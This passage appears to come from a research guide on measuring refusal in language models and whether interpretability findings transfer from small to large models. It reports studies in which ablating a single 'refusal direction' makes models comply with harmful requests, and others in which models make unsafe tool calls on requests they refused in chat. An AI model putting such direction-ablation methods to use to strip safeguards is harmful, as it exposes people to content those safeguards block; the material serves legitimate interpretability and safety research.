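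The same judge, with the same instructions, should score replies from both models. The researcher should also label about 100 replies from each model by hand, without knowing which model wrote them or whether an intervention was active. If the judge makes more errors on one model than the other, the researcher can correct for the difference or at least report it.

### Sampling error

A model that refuses 90 of 100 test requests might refuse noticeably more or fewer of another 100. The 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. This is the Wilson interval, which a short piece of Python computes:

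```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

binomtest(90, 100).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
```

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 84% to 96%. It works badly for small tests and for rates near 0 or 100%, which are common in research on refusal. If a model refuses all 100 requests, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many tests with 100 questions and found that the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

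Adding more requests narrows the confidence interval slowly. With 360 refusals in 400 requests, the interval is still 87% to 93%. Rewording each request four times is a poor substitute for finding new ones, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

Since both models receive the same requests, the researcher can compare them request by request. Suppose the small model refuses 90 of 100 requests and the large one refuses 84. If the large model answers 8 that the small one refuses, and refuses 2 that the small one answers, they disagree on 10. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so this difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 requests and the same proportions, the split would be 32 to 8, which would almost never happen by chance.

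### A reproduction on an 8 GB graphics card

In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) repeated the two tests on a single GPU with 8 GB of memory. He set the criteria before running any model. Ablation had to lower the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 50 percentage points from the baseline, and leave it at least 25 points below the rate with a random direction removed. Steering had to raise the rate on harmless requests by the same margins.

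Qwen2.5-1.5B met them all. The direction came from layer 14, which had worked best on the validation requests.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 16% |
| Refusal direction (removed for harmful, added for harmless) | 0% | 84% |
| Random direction (removed for harmful, added for harmless) | 100% | 9% |

Leung then drew new requests and computed the direction again. With ablation, the model still refused 12% of harmful requests, and with steering, it refused 94% of harmless ones. All the published rates are consistent with tests of 32 requests each. If so, the interval is 68% to 93% for the steering result of 84%, and 7% to 32% for the baseline of 16%. These intervals are wide but far apart, so even a very small test can detect an effect this large.

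Leung could not test the other model, Gemma 3 1B, for a 50-point drop in its refusal rate because it refused only about 40% of the harmful requests to begin with. He had set a minimum baseline of 50% for this reason, and he recorded the model as untestable instead of lowering the threshold. The result doesn't show whether Gemma 3 1B has a refusal direction.

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a Mistral model refused only 5 times in 15,160 replies, too few to compute a direction.

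Leung's scorer checked only for an opening refusal phrase, so small differences between his refusal rates mean little. The experiment also covers only one model of one size. But it shows that someone with a modest graphics card can reproduce the main finding, including the control that makes it convincing.

### Rescaling strength and depth

The same steering strength can have a much larger effect in one model than in another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steered with unit vectors and needed a strength of 100 in Gemma 2 9B but only 2.5 in Llama 3 8B, though the models are almost the same size. One reason is that activations differ in length between models. According to *Angular Steering* (2025), activation length grows steeply with depth, and at different rates even among models in the same family.

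Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction $c$ of the activation's typical length at that layer:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat r.$$

They tested concept directions in five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With unscaled directions, a fixed layer and a simple measure of the effect, larger models seemed easier to steer. The trend was no longer significant once they rescaled the strength and used held-out concepts to choose the layer and strength. The estimate does not rule out a moderate increase with size, and they tested only concepts in base models. Still, the result shows that a researcher could easily mistake a difference in units for an effect of scale.

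Setting $c$ = 1 is usually far too high. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied, activations were 244 to 391 units long, while the differences between classes were 33 to 59. Adding a vector as long as the activation would have moved the activations about seven times as far as the differences between classes. In the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues studied, the raw difference was between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, so about 0.05 to 0.5 is a reasonable range of $c$ to try.

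Adding $r$ itself also adapts to each model, because the length of $r$ is the distance between that model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This tests whether moving a harmless request's activation to where those of harmful requests lie produces a refusal. Using the same $c$ in both models tests whether an equally strong intervention has an equal effect. These tests can give different results, so the researcher should report the strength both as a multiple of $r$ and as a fraction of the activation's length.

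Layer indices also need rescaling. Raj defines relative depth as $\ell/(L-1)$, where $\ell$ is the layer's index, counting from zero, and $L$ is the number of layers. The table gives the relative depth of the layers selected using Arditi and colleagues' rule.

| Family | Chosen layer, small model | Same relative depth in large model | Chosen layer, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.8B and 72B | 15 of 24 | 52 | 62 of 80 |
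| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 14 of 32 | 36 | 21 of 80 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 12 of 32 | 31 | 25 of 80 |
| Yi, 6B and 34B | 20 of 32 | 38 | 37 of 60 |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 10 of 18 | 16 | 14 of 28 |

Relative depth works well for Yi and Gemma, but it is off by 10 layers for Qwen and 15 for Llama 2, in opposite directions. The rule may exaggerate these differences because it gives only the best layer, even when others do almost as well. The choice can also depend on a direction barely meeting one of the rule's conditions. In Llama 3 70B, adding the chosen direction brought the average refusal score on harmless requests to 0.13, just above the threshold of zero, compared with 7.7 in the 8B model. Another set of 32 validation requests might have led to a different layer.

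The small model's layer is therefore only a first guess for the large one. Scanning every layer of both models with the first-token score takes little compute, and the researcher can then examine the layers around each peak more closely. Raj examined nine layers in models that had 28 or 32 layers. To cover the same share of an 80-layer model, the researcher would need to examine about 23.

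## Whether findings about refusal hold from small models to large ones

Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in every chat model they tested, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so the direction is not limited to small models. Later studies disagree about how strongly it acts, where in the model refusal happens, and whether one direction is enough to describe refusal. These properties vary with model size, but they often vary more between model families and training recipes.

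### How models word their refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* compares how 16 models responded to the same 200 harmful requests. An AI judge recorded 13 features of each refusal, such as whether the model apologised, criticised the request or offered something else. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differed by only 2.4 percentage points per feature on average. Qwen3 8B and 32B differed by 8.7 points, and the share of refusals containing an apology rose from 14% at 8B to 61% at 32B.

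The average difference between the 8B and 70B Llama models is too small to mean much. When the team resent 138 of the requests to 13 of the models, the features shifted by an average of 3.0 points. The two Llama models did differ more on some features. For example, the 8B model gave no reason for 77% of its refusals, compared with 68% for the 70B model.

The Qwen difference is well above that noise, but size may not be the cause, because the two models had different post-training. The paper also suggests training methods as a possible cause. Developers can use training to change how often models apologise when they refuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024 and in 0 to 4% by early 2026.

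Size may matter more when a model has to notice that it can't answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests models on answering questions from supplied documents, some of which don't support an answer. Llama's accuracy at refusing the unanswerable questions was 3.1 times as high at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion. OLMo's rose from 5.1% to 19.3% with size, while Qwen's stayed below 17% at every size. A refusal counted as accurate only if the model also gave the right reason, and many wrongly said that information was missing, so these scores don't measure how often the models refused. The task is also closer to reading comprehension than to declining a harmful request.

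### One direction or several

*Refusal Structure Across Models* reports a test of directional ablation on seven small chat models. It gives each model's highest compliance with harmful requests after a single direction was removed.

| Model | Peak compliance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% |
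| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% |

In Qwen 1.8B, the directions computed at different layers become very similar in the later part of the network, and removing one of them stops most refusals. In Llama 3.2 1B, each layer's direction resembles only those of nearby layers. According to the write-up, refusal in this model is spread over several directions, and the 3B model behaves similarly.

Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2B have a clear direction despite being smaller than Llama 3.2 3B, so size alone doesn't explain why a single direction seems to emerge in larger Llama models. The two Llama 3.2 models are also pruned and distilled, which could have changed how they refuse.

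The procedure may also be partly responsible. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance was 80% with the direction from layer 9, 34% with the one from layer 10 and 30% with the one from layer 12. Yet Arditi and colleagues removed nearly all refusals in the closely related Llama 3 8B with a direction from layer 12. They searched over token positions as well as layers, whereas this test compares only layers. A wider search might find a more effective direction in the Llama 3.2 models.

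#### Different directions for different refusals

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* challenges the single-direction account more directly. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of the 11 refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Steering along almost any of them made the model refuse more, but how it refused depended on the direction. Directions from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

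The paper describes the directions' effects on refusal rates as nearly identical, but this is partly because the steering was so strong. The test set was built so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of both, whichever direction the team used. The directions' effects can't differ much when nearly all of them make the model refuse almost everything. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both rates at about 50%.

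The directions differed more clearly under ablation. In Gemma, ablating a direction computed from a single category stopped at most 14.1% of refusals, but ablating one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 39.1% and 69.5%. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so these results fit Arditi and colleagues' finding better than the paper's title suggests. One direction can control most refusals if the researcher computes it from a broad enough set of requests.

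To explain the overlap, the team used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation with a few active features from a large set. Some features were active in every kind of refusal and others only in particular kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with ten refusal features raised refusal much as the original directions did, while random features had a far weaker effect.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts. They compared requests that a model can't answer, such as for a fictional person's phone number, with requests that it shouldn't answer, such as for a real person's. They paired each request with a harmless one that had nearly the same wording. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where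 they were most similar, and the two kinds had more distinct features in later layers.

A probe trained on safety refusals identified refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A direction computed from unanswerable questions may therefore leave out much of what makes a model refuse harmful ones.

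Both studies cover only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* explicitly makes no claim about models of 70 billion or more, where additional circuitry might let the directions act more independently. A researcher could test this without a sparse autoencoder for the large model by computing the 11 directions in Llama 3.1 70B and checking whether the mixed direction still stops most refusals.

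### Steering models of 70 billion parameters

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Each model chose between a refusal and a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the team measured how much steering changed its choices. The effect shrank with size. They fitted the curve

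$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions.

The curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models, and a further fivefold increase in size makes almost no difference. The curve has three adjustable numbers and only three points to fit, so a close fit can't show whether the relationship is exponential.

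The team suggests that the additional computation in larger models overwhelms the added vector. But they didn't set the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length, so the vector may have been weaker relative to the activations in larger models. Rescaling it might reduce the apparent effect of model size, as it helped to do for Wu and colleagues' concept directions.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) points to the same explanation. It reports experiments that steered Llama 3 8B and 70B towards several behaviours at a range of strengths. The 70B model needed stronger steering than the 8B model to reach the same peak effect, and its text deteriorated less at high strengths. If the experiments had used only one moderate strength, the larger model would have looked harder to steer.

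An older experiment found no steady decline either. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) studied how Llama 2 chat models suppress a correct answer when the prompt forbids it. The prohibition cut the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 1,100 in the 7B model, 18,000 in the 13B model and 6,000 in the 70B model. Full suppression took 36 components in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model. Obeying such an instruction and refusing a harmful request both involve holding back an answer the model could give, but they are not the same behavior.

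### Refusal when models use tools

Chat models increasingly act as agents that can call tools to search records, send money or change files. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models that refused a harmful request in chat would also avoid carrying it out with tools. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law. Fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as one that retrieved protected patient data.

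With tools available, the models acted on some requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3 14B made an unsafe call for 52% of those requests, Mistral 7B for 29%, Llama 3.1 70B for 23%, Gemma 3 27B for 13% and Command R 7B for 10%. These rates didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. Command R's rate was low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

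The team then computed a refusal direction in each model. The first two columns of results below come from ordinary chat and the last two from tool use.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after ablation | Harmless requests refused after steering | AUC for predicting unsafe calls | Unsafe calls prevented by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 0% | 0.76 | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 41%, half the replies garbled | 0.77 | 34% |
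| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 33% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 1% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 24% | 0.86 | 13% |

Ablation reduced refusal in three models and increased it in the other two. In Gemma, ablating the unmodified direction garbled the replies, so its ablation figures use a direction from which the average activation was first removed.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well low activation along the direction predicts an unsafe call. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case has lower activation than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. The direction was a useful predictor in all five models and most useful in the largest.

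Predicting an unsafe call is easier than preventing one. In the patching test, the team reset the activation along the direction to its value in the matching chat request. This prevented only 13 to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but that figure is based on a small number of unsafe calls, and nearly all of the improvement came from the model making no call at all. Across the five models, 80 to 96% of the calls that remained after patching were still unsafe, so the direction seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

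The weak ablation result in Llama 3.1 70B is more likely due to the choice of layer than to a single direction mattering less in large models. Gupta and colleagues picked the layer with the largest difference between harmful and harmless activations. Activation vectors generally get longer with depth, so this rule favours late layers. With it they picked layer 67 of 80, whereas Arditi and colleagues had used their own rule to pick layer 25 in Llama 3 70B.

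The direction at layer 67 also failed the earlier team's test for side effects on harmless requests, though directions at 11 of the 41 candidate layers in Llama passed. In a control experiment, removing the layer 67 direction lowered Llama's refusal rate from 69% to 62%. Removing the direction of Llama's average activation, which isn't specific to refusal, lowered the rate to 34%. Someone should repeat the experiment at an earlier layer before drawing conclusions about model size.

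### Where refusal happens

Ali and colleagues found that steering worked best about 40% of the way through all three Llama 2 models. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* reports that the best layer for steering Llama 3 was 15 of 32 in the 8B model (48% of the depth) and 29 of 80 in the 70B model (37%). The layer Arditi and colleagues chose also came slightly earlier in the larger Llama 3 model, but later in the larger Qwen model.

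Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the attention heads involved in refusal in 12 models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. He paired requests that were harmful, or politically sensitive in China, with similar but unproblematic ones. In the three models he studied most closely, he found a head about halfway through the network that helps trigger refusal, followed by heads that strengthen the signal. Disabling the triggering head reduced the contributions of most of the later heads he tested.

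Disabling the triggering head in Phi-4-mini had little effect on what the model wrote. Human raters judged that 32 of 33 refusals remained. Intervening on ten heads in several layers left only 8 of 33.

Frank also compared four pairs of models from the same generation. He tested each head by swapping its activation between paired requests, and separately by weakening the component that distinguishes sensitive requests. The table gives the relative depth of the head he selected in the swapping test and the strongest effect of a single head in the weakening test. The effect is the increase in the log-probability the model assigned to the reply to the unproblematic request, in nats per token.

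| Pair | Depth of selected head | Strongest single-head effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 50% → 90% | 1.015 → 0.129 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 41% → 95% | 1.422 → 0.083 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 47% → 88% | 0.137 → 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 89% → 99% | 0.906 → 0.016 |

Frank gives depths of 33% and 79% for the Phi-4 pair, but the models have 32 and 40 layers, so the correct figures are 41% and 95%.

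In every pair, the larger model's selected head was deeper and its strongest single effect was weaker. Weaker effects are unsurprising, since larger models spread the computation over more heads. The change in depth is less certain. In Gemma 2, the head with the strongest effect in the weakening test was at 50% depth in the smaller model and 57% in the larger. Frank also ran the swapping test only on a shortlist of heads. The shortlist for Qwen3 8B covered ten of 1,152 heads, and one of the same length would cover an even smaller share of the 32B model's 4,096.

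The Llama models in Frank's wider sample show the opposite pattern. The selected head was at 96% of the depth in Llama 3.2 3B and 33% in Llama 3.3 70B, and the strongest single-head effect was about ten times as large in the 70B model. Frank doesn't count them as a pair because they belong to different generations and the 3B model was pruned. Still, the early position of the head he found in the 70B model agrees with the steering studies. So far, refusal seems to occur later in larger Qwen models but at the same depth or earlier in larger Llama models, so a depth measured in one family doesn't reliably predict the depth in another.

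The heads Frank found in Qwen3 8B may have more to do with politically sensitive topics than with refusing harmful requests. His 120 sensitive requests for that model were about Chinese politics, and it refused only nine of them. It mostly gave factual, slanted or evasive answers.

#### A location that stays the same

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) report that a probe could tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the same component in five Mamba models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99. Mamba models use a continually updated internal state instead of attention, and this component controls how much each token changes that state.

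This result is narrower than finding a stable location for refusal, because the five models were base models without refusal training. The probe found information about harm, which a model can have without refusing anything. The team also tested a code-writing Mamba model that rarely refused. A probe separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly in that model, but steering never made it refuse without garbling its text.

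Even in a Mamba chat model, the component doesn't seem to cause refusal. When the researchers replaced its values with a constant average, the model refused 23 of 24 harmful requests, compared with 22 before. They conclude that the component is a good place to read the signal, but that the model computes it elsewhere. The result therefore gives little guidance on which layers or heads to examine in Llama 3.1 70B.

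### Separating size from family and training

None of these comparisons changes only size. The table lists what else differs, starting with the closest matches.

| Comparison | Known differences besides size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B and 70B | Few, though Meta does not describe post-training in full |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | Few, though Alibaba does not describe post-training in full |
| Llama 2, 7B, 13B and 70B | The 70B model shares some attention computations between heads |
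| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Few; Google trained both on a larger model's predictions |
| Phi-4-mini and Phi-4 | Tokenizer and training data |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Imitation of a larger model in the 8B model, reinforcement learning in the 32B model |
| Llama 3.2 1B or 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | Pruning, training on larger models' predictions, and post-training |
| The five tool-using models | Family, design and training |

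In the most closely matched Llama pairs, the small and large models refuse in similar words, respond to steering once it is strong enough, and respond best when steered at roughly similar depths. These similarities are the best reason to expect a finding about refusal in Llama 3.1 8B to hold in the 70B version. The Qwen2.5 pair is about as well matched, but its strongest single-head effect is more than 50 times smaller in the larger model. A refusal direction is therefore more likely to carry over than the importance of a particular head.

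Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed that changing a model's training can have large effects even when its size stays fixed. In *RefusalBench*, a 7-billion-parameter model was 3.4 times as accurate at refusing unanswerable questions after preference optimisation as after supervised fine-tuning. That is slightly more than the gain from Llama 8B to 70B on the same kind of task.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also attributes a difference between families to training. In one test, Qwen3 1.7B almost never declined factual questions, unlike a small Llama model. Qwen3 4B behaved like the 1.7B model, so the paper concludes that family or post-training matters here and size does not. But the larger Qwen3 model has only a little over twice as many parameters as the smaller one, so the result can't rule out a change at 70 billion. The paper acknowledges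 that a clean test would change the training recipe within one family.

The largest model in these comparisons has 72 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the findings hold in Llama 3.1 405B. The transformers whose internals they examine also have only one MLP block per layer. A mixture-of-experts model has several, and it might send a harmful request through different blocks from a harmless one. Refusal could then depend partly on which blocks are used, and a refusal direction from a small model without experts might not reveal this.

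A more direct test would start from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and train each with two refusal recipes separately, using the same examples for both sizes. Comparing the four models would show how much size matters under each recipe and how much the recipe matters at each size. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much refusal varies by chance.

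## Whether a circuit found in a small model appears in a larger one

Researchers understand how models do some simple tasks much better than they understand refusal. For a few of these tasks, they have traced the computation step by step in a small model, then looked for the same circuit in larger ones. The larger models usually use the same steps and the same kinds of attention head, but the particular heads and their depths usually differ.

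### The name-prediction circuit

The standard example comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task also used in NNsight's speed tests. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 heads that are mostly responsible for this completion.

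The measure of performance is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. GPT-2 Small averages 3.56, and at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John".

To find the circuit, the team used path patching, a form of activation patching in which a changed head can affect only one chosen destination, such as the output or a particular later head. They started with the heads that act directly on the output and worked backwards. In the order the model runs them, the steps are:

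1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. Induction heads, the kind that help complete "Dursley" from its first letter, reach the same result through "went", the word that followed the first "John".
2. At the final word, "to", inhibition heads collect this information and use it to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
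3. Name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score as the next word.

On its own, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again made GPT-2 Small prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John caused no such problem. This test needs only the model's output, so it is an easy first check on whether a larger model might use the same method.

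The circuit is not complete, however. Removing all three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but still found sets of heads whose removal damaged the circuit far more or far less than it damaged the full model. So if disabling a head changes nothing, the model may still normally use it. Backup heads could be one reason Phi-4-mini kept refusing after Frank disabled its triggering head.

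### The same task in larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: name prediction, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing a year so that a war ends after it begins, and matching a verb to its subject. For each task, they scored the connections between components with a gradient method similar to attribution patching, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

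The team checked the algorithm in detail only for name prediction. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. In the models from 160 million parameters up, they measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected kinds of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit differed in having no duplicate-token heads, so induction heads detected the repeated name.

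The algorithm therefore transfers between model sizes, as do the kinds of component, with that exception. But the share is just over 50%, so a good deal could also depend on other mechanisms, which might differ between sizes.

Individual heads did not keep the same role even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model's performance held up because other heads took on the role. These changes give us little reason to expect head 6 of layer 4 in a small model to have a fixed counterpart in a large one. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tries to learn such a correspondence instead of assuming it.

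Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.9 for years. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the result for years is significant. The trend is still plausible, since the team found that larger models spread the same role over more heads.

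#### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeated the path patching in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times as large as GPT-2 Small, and found all the same kinds of head working in the same order.

The depths matched less well. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, they are in layers 12 and 13. A researcher who looked for them at the same relative depth as in Small, around layers 15 to 17, would have found name movers instead.

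The same kind of head can also help in one model and hurt in another, so finding it in a larger model isn't enough to show which it does there. GPT-2 Small has two negative heads, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. They attend to the correct name, so they make the prediction worse. The negative head in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second "John", which is the wrong name, and lowers its score. This head has a larger direct effect on the prediction than any other. Tigges and colleagues found that similar heads help in Pythia too.

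### Repairing errors in the larger model

Merullo and colleagues also used the circuit to correct GPT-2 Medium's mistakes on another task. After a solved example, the prompt lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among them.

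The team traced the circuit for the colour task separately and compared it with the one for names. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same. The circuit for completing years shared only 17% of its components with the one for names. In both the colour and name tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. In the colour task, however, heads that gather information about the question direct the mover heads' attention, and the inhibition heads contribute nothing useful. They spread their attention over all three colours instead of singling out the wrong ones.

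The researchers based a repair on the name circuit, forcing three inhibition heads and the negative head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative head.

Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the researchers had to know the answer to direct the heads to the wrong colours, and the negative head lowers the score of anything it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Their direct effect on the output is too small to explain the gain, so they had to work through the mover heads, as they do in the name circuit. After the intervention, the mover heads did attend less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

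The algorithm from GPT-2 Small correctly predicted how heads in GPT-2 Medium would affect one another, even on a different task. It could not be used to identify those heads, so the team had to find them in the larger model by patching.

Larger models may also share fewer heads between tasks. In a quicker analysis, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the name task with the ten for the colour task. Five were the same in GPT-2 Large, but none were the same in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Mover heads were still important for both tasks in GPT-2 XL, but each task used different ones. Finding a head that matters for one kind of prompt in a small model may therefore be of little help in finding the head that matters for a related kind in a large model.

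### Circuits at 70 billion parameters

All of those models would fit on a laptop. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the same techniques to Chinchilla, a closed 70-billion-parameter model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the letter beside it.

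The team could not compare the circuit with one in a smaller model because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% when it had to answer with a letter, about the same as guessing. It scored 32% when the team instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the full text of each answer, so it had some of the knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% with letters. The team also tested the models on questions that needed no knowledge, where they only had to give the letter of the option that matched a given word. Only the largest model did better than chance.

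The paper suggests that the smaller Chinchilla models failed at multiple-choice questions because the format was rare in their training data. Current models with 8 billion parameters handle it easily, so size may not be the obstacle. A researcher could now look for this circuit in both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, a comparison that the Chinchilla family didn't allow.

In Chinchilla, 45 of about 5,200 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the six MMLU topics the team used, which they had chosen because Chinchilla did well on them. The 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, bring information about the right answer to the end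 of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues borrowed that name for heads with a similar role in the colour task. This hints that a kind of component recurs in models that differ in size by a factor of about 200, although the tasks differ and nobody has compared the heads directly.

The team could only partly explain the correct-letter heads. They guessed that the heads look for "the *n*th item in a list", in which case the labels shouldn't matter. They replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters and tested a simplified version of the heads based on this idea, which recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Two of the components with the largest direct effects also had much smaller total effects, for reasons the team could not establish. The methods scaled to 70 billion parameters,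 but testing only the usual labels would have produced too simple an account.

#### Tracking what characters believe

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) described the algorithm Llama 3 70B uses for a harder task. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

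According to the paper, the model first labels each character, container and drink as first or second. It uses these labels to work out that the answer is the second drink, then looks back at the story to find that drink. The researchers tested this by patching in activations from another story, with the characters and containers in the opposite order and "tea" as the answer. Patching the last token after layer 56 of 80 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Patching it anywhere from layer 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is not the answer to either story. The middle layers evidently carried the label "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

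The team used NNsight and also analysed Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. They chose models that did the task well and used only examples that each model answered correctly. The "beer" test would work well for comparing models of different sizes because it identifies a step in the algorithm without requiring the models to use the same layers or heads. The comparison first requires checking whether a laptop-sized model can answer the questions.

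#### A reported overlap

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares circuits in Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. It measures overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. It reports an overlap of 0.82 for modular arithmetic, 0.74 for factual questions and 0.67 for a third task. These figures are high, but they depend on which connections count as the same. The method matches features whose activations correlate, so accepting weaker correlations would give a higher overlap. The figures don't show that a particular head in the small model has a counterpart in the large one, and they are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than an intervention with a predicted result.

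### Circuits in different model families

Comparing models of about the same size shows how much a circuit can vary for reasons other than size. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), models saw sums with answers that were one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and had to continue the pattern. The circuit in Gemma 2 9B had three groups of attention heads. The same groups appeared in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, with small variations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identified two kinds of head in Qwen2.5 models, then found both in four other models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. Disabling one kind impaired the other in all four, as it had in Qwen2.5.

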